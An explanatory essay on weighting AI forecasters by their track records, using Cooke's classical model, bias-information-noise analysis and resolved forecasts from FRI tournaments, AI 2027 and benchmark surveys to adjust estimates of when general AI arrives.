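Forecasts that have already resolved can help the official judge which of her assumptions are right, something a sensitivity table can't do. There are dozens of these forecasts about AI, covering benchmark scores, company revenues and the length of tasks that AI can complete. From them she can learn something about how much weight each forecaster deserves, in which direction each tends to err, and how often they are wrong together.

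### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for turning a track record into weights, called the classical model. The analyst asks each expert the questions she cares about, along with some seed questions whose answers she knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

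The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If a share sₖ of *N* answers fell in interval *k*, and the expert had promised a share pₖ, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and looks up how often a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds it. The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question it is

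Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/uₖ),

where uₖ is the fraction of all plausible answers that interval *k* covers. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and falls to zero if calibration is below a cutoff such as 0.05.

In this invented example, two forecasters predict ten benchmark scores between 0 and 100, and both give a median of 60 every time:

| | 90% range | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
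|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious forecaster | 40–80 | 0, 3, 6, 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 80% |
| Confident forecaster | 50–70 | 0, 3, 4, 3 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 20% |

The confident forecaster is twice as informative but has three scores above his range, where we would expect about 0.5. If a fourth had been there, his calibration would be 0.008 and he would get no weight. Calibration usually determines the weights because it can fall by powers of ten, while information seldom differs between forecasters by more than a small factor.

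Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined past studies in 2017 and found that these weights usually beat equal weights on seed questions they had held back. This supports the method for questions that resemble the seeds. An official who wants weights for a forecast of 2040 has seeds from 2025, which may not resemble the question being forecast.

### Bias, information and noise

Cooke's weighting also loses useful information from forecasters whose errors are consistent. Someone whose predicted waits are always exactly twice the actual ones would get almost no weight, although halving his predictions would make him the best forecaster on the panel.

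Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate such errors in *Bias, Information, Noise*. In their model, an event happens if a quantity Z* ends up above zero. The forecaster can't see Z* and works from a signal *Z*. Bias is the difference between the averages of *Z* and Z*. Information is the covariance of *Z* and Z*, or how closely the signal follows the truth. Noise is the part of the signal's variance that is unrelated to the event. With enough resolved questions, the model can estimate all three.

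Bias, noise and lack of information call for different remedies. The official can subtract a bias, and she can reduce noise by averaging several forecasters whose noise is independent. She can't supply missing information by adjusting the numbers, so she should give little weight to a forecaster who gives 8 years for every milestone. In the intelligence tournaments that Satopää and Salikhov's group studied, training, teamwork and selecting talented people each made forecasts more accurate, and a good part of each gain came from reducing noise.

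### AI forecasts have missed in both directions

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved, and domain experts gave 24.6%. For the Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

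Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million for experts and 0.32 million for superforecasters. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. If the official gives AI experts extra weight because of their results, she may partly be rewarding experts' optimism about their own field, which happened to make AI forecasts more accurate in those years.

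The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has also underestimated the pace of AI progress so far. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader objected that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. With 15 problems, such a score has a standard error of 12 percentage points from chance. The median for 2026 was still far too low, because the question counts the best score achieved, even if luck contributed to it.

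In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The experts' forecast implies that the horizon doubles every seven months, which was the older pace. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

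People who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. In a survey for 2025, 421 forecasters, most of them fairly junior AI professionals, predicted where five benchmarks would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI lists the scores, and the last column here divides the actual gain by the gain in the median forecast:

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
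| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it came to $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Cotra, who came third, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Adjusting all of them toward faster AI progress would have improved her revenue forecasts but worsened her benchmark forecasts.

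The forecasters with the earliest dates have mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to get the 65% figure, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

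By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because they dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. In the most recent scoring, published in late October, Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were also slightly too early. Events they had said were six months away took six to 18 months.

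Metaculus moved its median for a "weakly general" AI system from September 2027, in the undated listing, to August 2028, in a listing from July 2026. That alone doesn't prove an error, since any median moves later as time passes without the event. The official should watch the probability for a fixed date, such as the end of 2028. In a good forecast, nobody can tell in advance whether that probability will rise or fall next.

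### Many questions, few surprises

Suppose the official starts with equal weights on the tournament's experts and superforecasters, and treats the four AI results as separate evidence. The experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These ratios multiply to 65, which would raise the experts' weight to 98%.

But language models improved faster than most people expected, which raised the scores on all three benchmarks and probably helped at the Olympiad too, so anyone who failed to foresee this progress was likely to miss on all four. If she counts the four results as one question of typical strength, she takes the fourth root of 65, which is 2.8, and the experts' weight is 74%. If she counts them as two questions, their weight is 89%.

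The same adjustment can reverse Cooke's weights. If the ten benchmark scores in the earlier example provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, the calibration scores become 0.87 for the cautious forecaster and 0.53 for the confident one. The confident forecaster then gets 56% of the weight instead of 20%, because three questions are too few to show that his ranges are too narrow.

Five benchmarks in one year seem to count as more than one independent question, though probably fewer than five. Epoch AI observes that scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath correlate with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five measure one underlying capability. But the forecasters' errors in 2025 went in both directions, with software scores below the forecast and cybersecurity scores above it.

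Resolved questions can also reveal the error that forecasters share, which a single round of forecasts cannot. Individual errors mostly cancel in a median of 421 answers, so nearly all of the remaining error is shared. On the log scale, the five paces in the table differ from 1 by a root mean square of about 0.38, which is a factor of 1.5. If each person's individual error had a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between two people's errors would be 0.38²/(0.38² + 0.5²) = 0.37. The 0.5 is invented, and a point gained on a benchmark is a crude unit of progress, but this is a way to estimate ρ from outcomes instead of assuming it. The factor of 1.5 is also close to the 1.6 that the official assumed for the shared error in her hierarchical model.

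### Correcting a date

If progress runs at *q* times the forecast pace, a wait of *y* years becomes *y*/*q*, so on the log-years scale the correction subtracts ln *q*. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, *q* is 0.65. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025 and showed AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrive at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

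For forecasters who have been too slow, the correction brings dates forward. Take the official's combined forecast of general AI from Metaculus and FRI's experts, with a median wait of 11.7 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. Suppose AI has been passing short-term milestones in half the time these forecasters expected (an invented figure). If a share *t* of that bias carries over to their long-term forecast, the median becomes 11.7/2^t:

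| Share of the bias that carries over | Median wait | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 years | 36% | 67% |
| Half | 8.3 years | 24% | 54% |
| None | 11.7 years | 15% | 40% |
| Half, in the opposite direction | 16.5 years | 8% | 27% |

Although she has measured the bias perfectly in every row, the probability for 2030 varies more than fourfold. The last row is plausible, because forecasters could underestimate benchmark scores and still expect AI that can do an office job to follow high scores sooner than it will. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures for 2025 are evidence against his view.

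Forecasters may already have corrected their own bias, in which case a further correction can overshoot. When the grading of *AI 2027* appeared in February 2026, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for full coding automation to 2029. If the official had divided his remaining wait by 0.65, she would have moved the date to about late 2031. In April he moved it earlier, to mid-2028, as the AI Futures Project reports. The 65% described a scenario from the year before, and his 2029 forecast already accounted for much of that scenario's error. Metaculus' forecasters have also moved their date earlier by decades since 2020, so part of any bias in their older forecasts has probably gone.

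### From months to decades

Tournament results give only limited help in estimating how much short-term forecasting skill carries over to long-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Weighting participants by their short-term accuracy would therefore leave the group's long-term forecast roughly where equal weights put it. Short-term skill may still be useful over longer periods, because nobody knows yet which of the long-term views are right.

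Weighting forecasters by accuracy would also have gained little, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing the better group would have.

Most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within a year or so. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The official's median wait of 11.7 years is about 14 times 300 days. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress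 from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. When Prieto (2023) analysed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 69 had resolved. Few of the longest questions can have been among them, because those resolve last.

Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over to a different kind of question, even one with the same horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but about a year ago FRI found them significantly worse at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

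AI forecasters might eventually provide a long track record without years of waiting. Their developers can give them a snapshot of old data and rerun a past forecast, which nobody can do with a person. In principle, the official could have an AI forecast 2026 from what people knew in 2016 and measure its errors at ten years. But ordinary language models have read about the decade in between, so she would need a capable model trained only on text from before 2016.

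### The missing record for AGI

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. For AGI itself, the record consists of old predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also concluded that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but AI Impacts later traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

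The predictions may cluster at 15 to 25 years because people choose dates that are near enough to be interesting but too far off to embarrass them. Three of the official's four medians for general AI, those from AI Impacts and FRI's two groups, are still 15 to 25 years away, but she can't infer from this that they are wrong. Until AGI arrives, the record can only show which predictions were too early. Someone who has said "not within ten years" every year since 1950 may have no failed predictions so far and could still be badly wrong today.

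However, we can compare rival forecasters before AGI arrives if their views imply different developments in the meantime. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives that about a 6% chance, and its author wishes Anthropic had also published predictions for the period before then.

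The Forecasting Research Institute has searched for such questions systematically by bringing together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One side put the probability at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, change their minds the most.

Many natural choices do badly on that test. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine. But a "no", which both groups think far more likely, would multiply them by only 0.91/0.99 = 0.92, moving equal weights to 48% for the experts and 52% for the superforecasters. The share of junior staff among new hires at 15 large technology companies is closer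 to the official's concern with office work, but FRI's experts expect it to be 7.8% in 2040 and its superforecasters 10%, and these forecasts are too similar to distinguish the two groups.

A question is useful when the early and late forecasters disagree on it and neither is nearly certain. If the early forecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will complete week-long office projects unaided by the end of 2027, the late forecaster gives 20%, and both start with equal weight, a "yes" changes their weights to 78% and 22%, and a "no" changes them to 27% and 73%.

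The official can also ask each forecaster now for two long-term forecasts, one if the milestone happens and one if it doesn't. If a forecaster answers 6 years and 14 years, the official learns how much he thinks the short-term result should change his long-term forecast, before he can adjust his answer to the outcome. If another forecaster answers 12 years either way, the milestone has no bearing on his long-term forecast, and the official shouldn't correct that forecast because he predicted the milestone wrongly.
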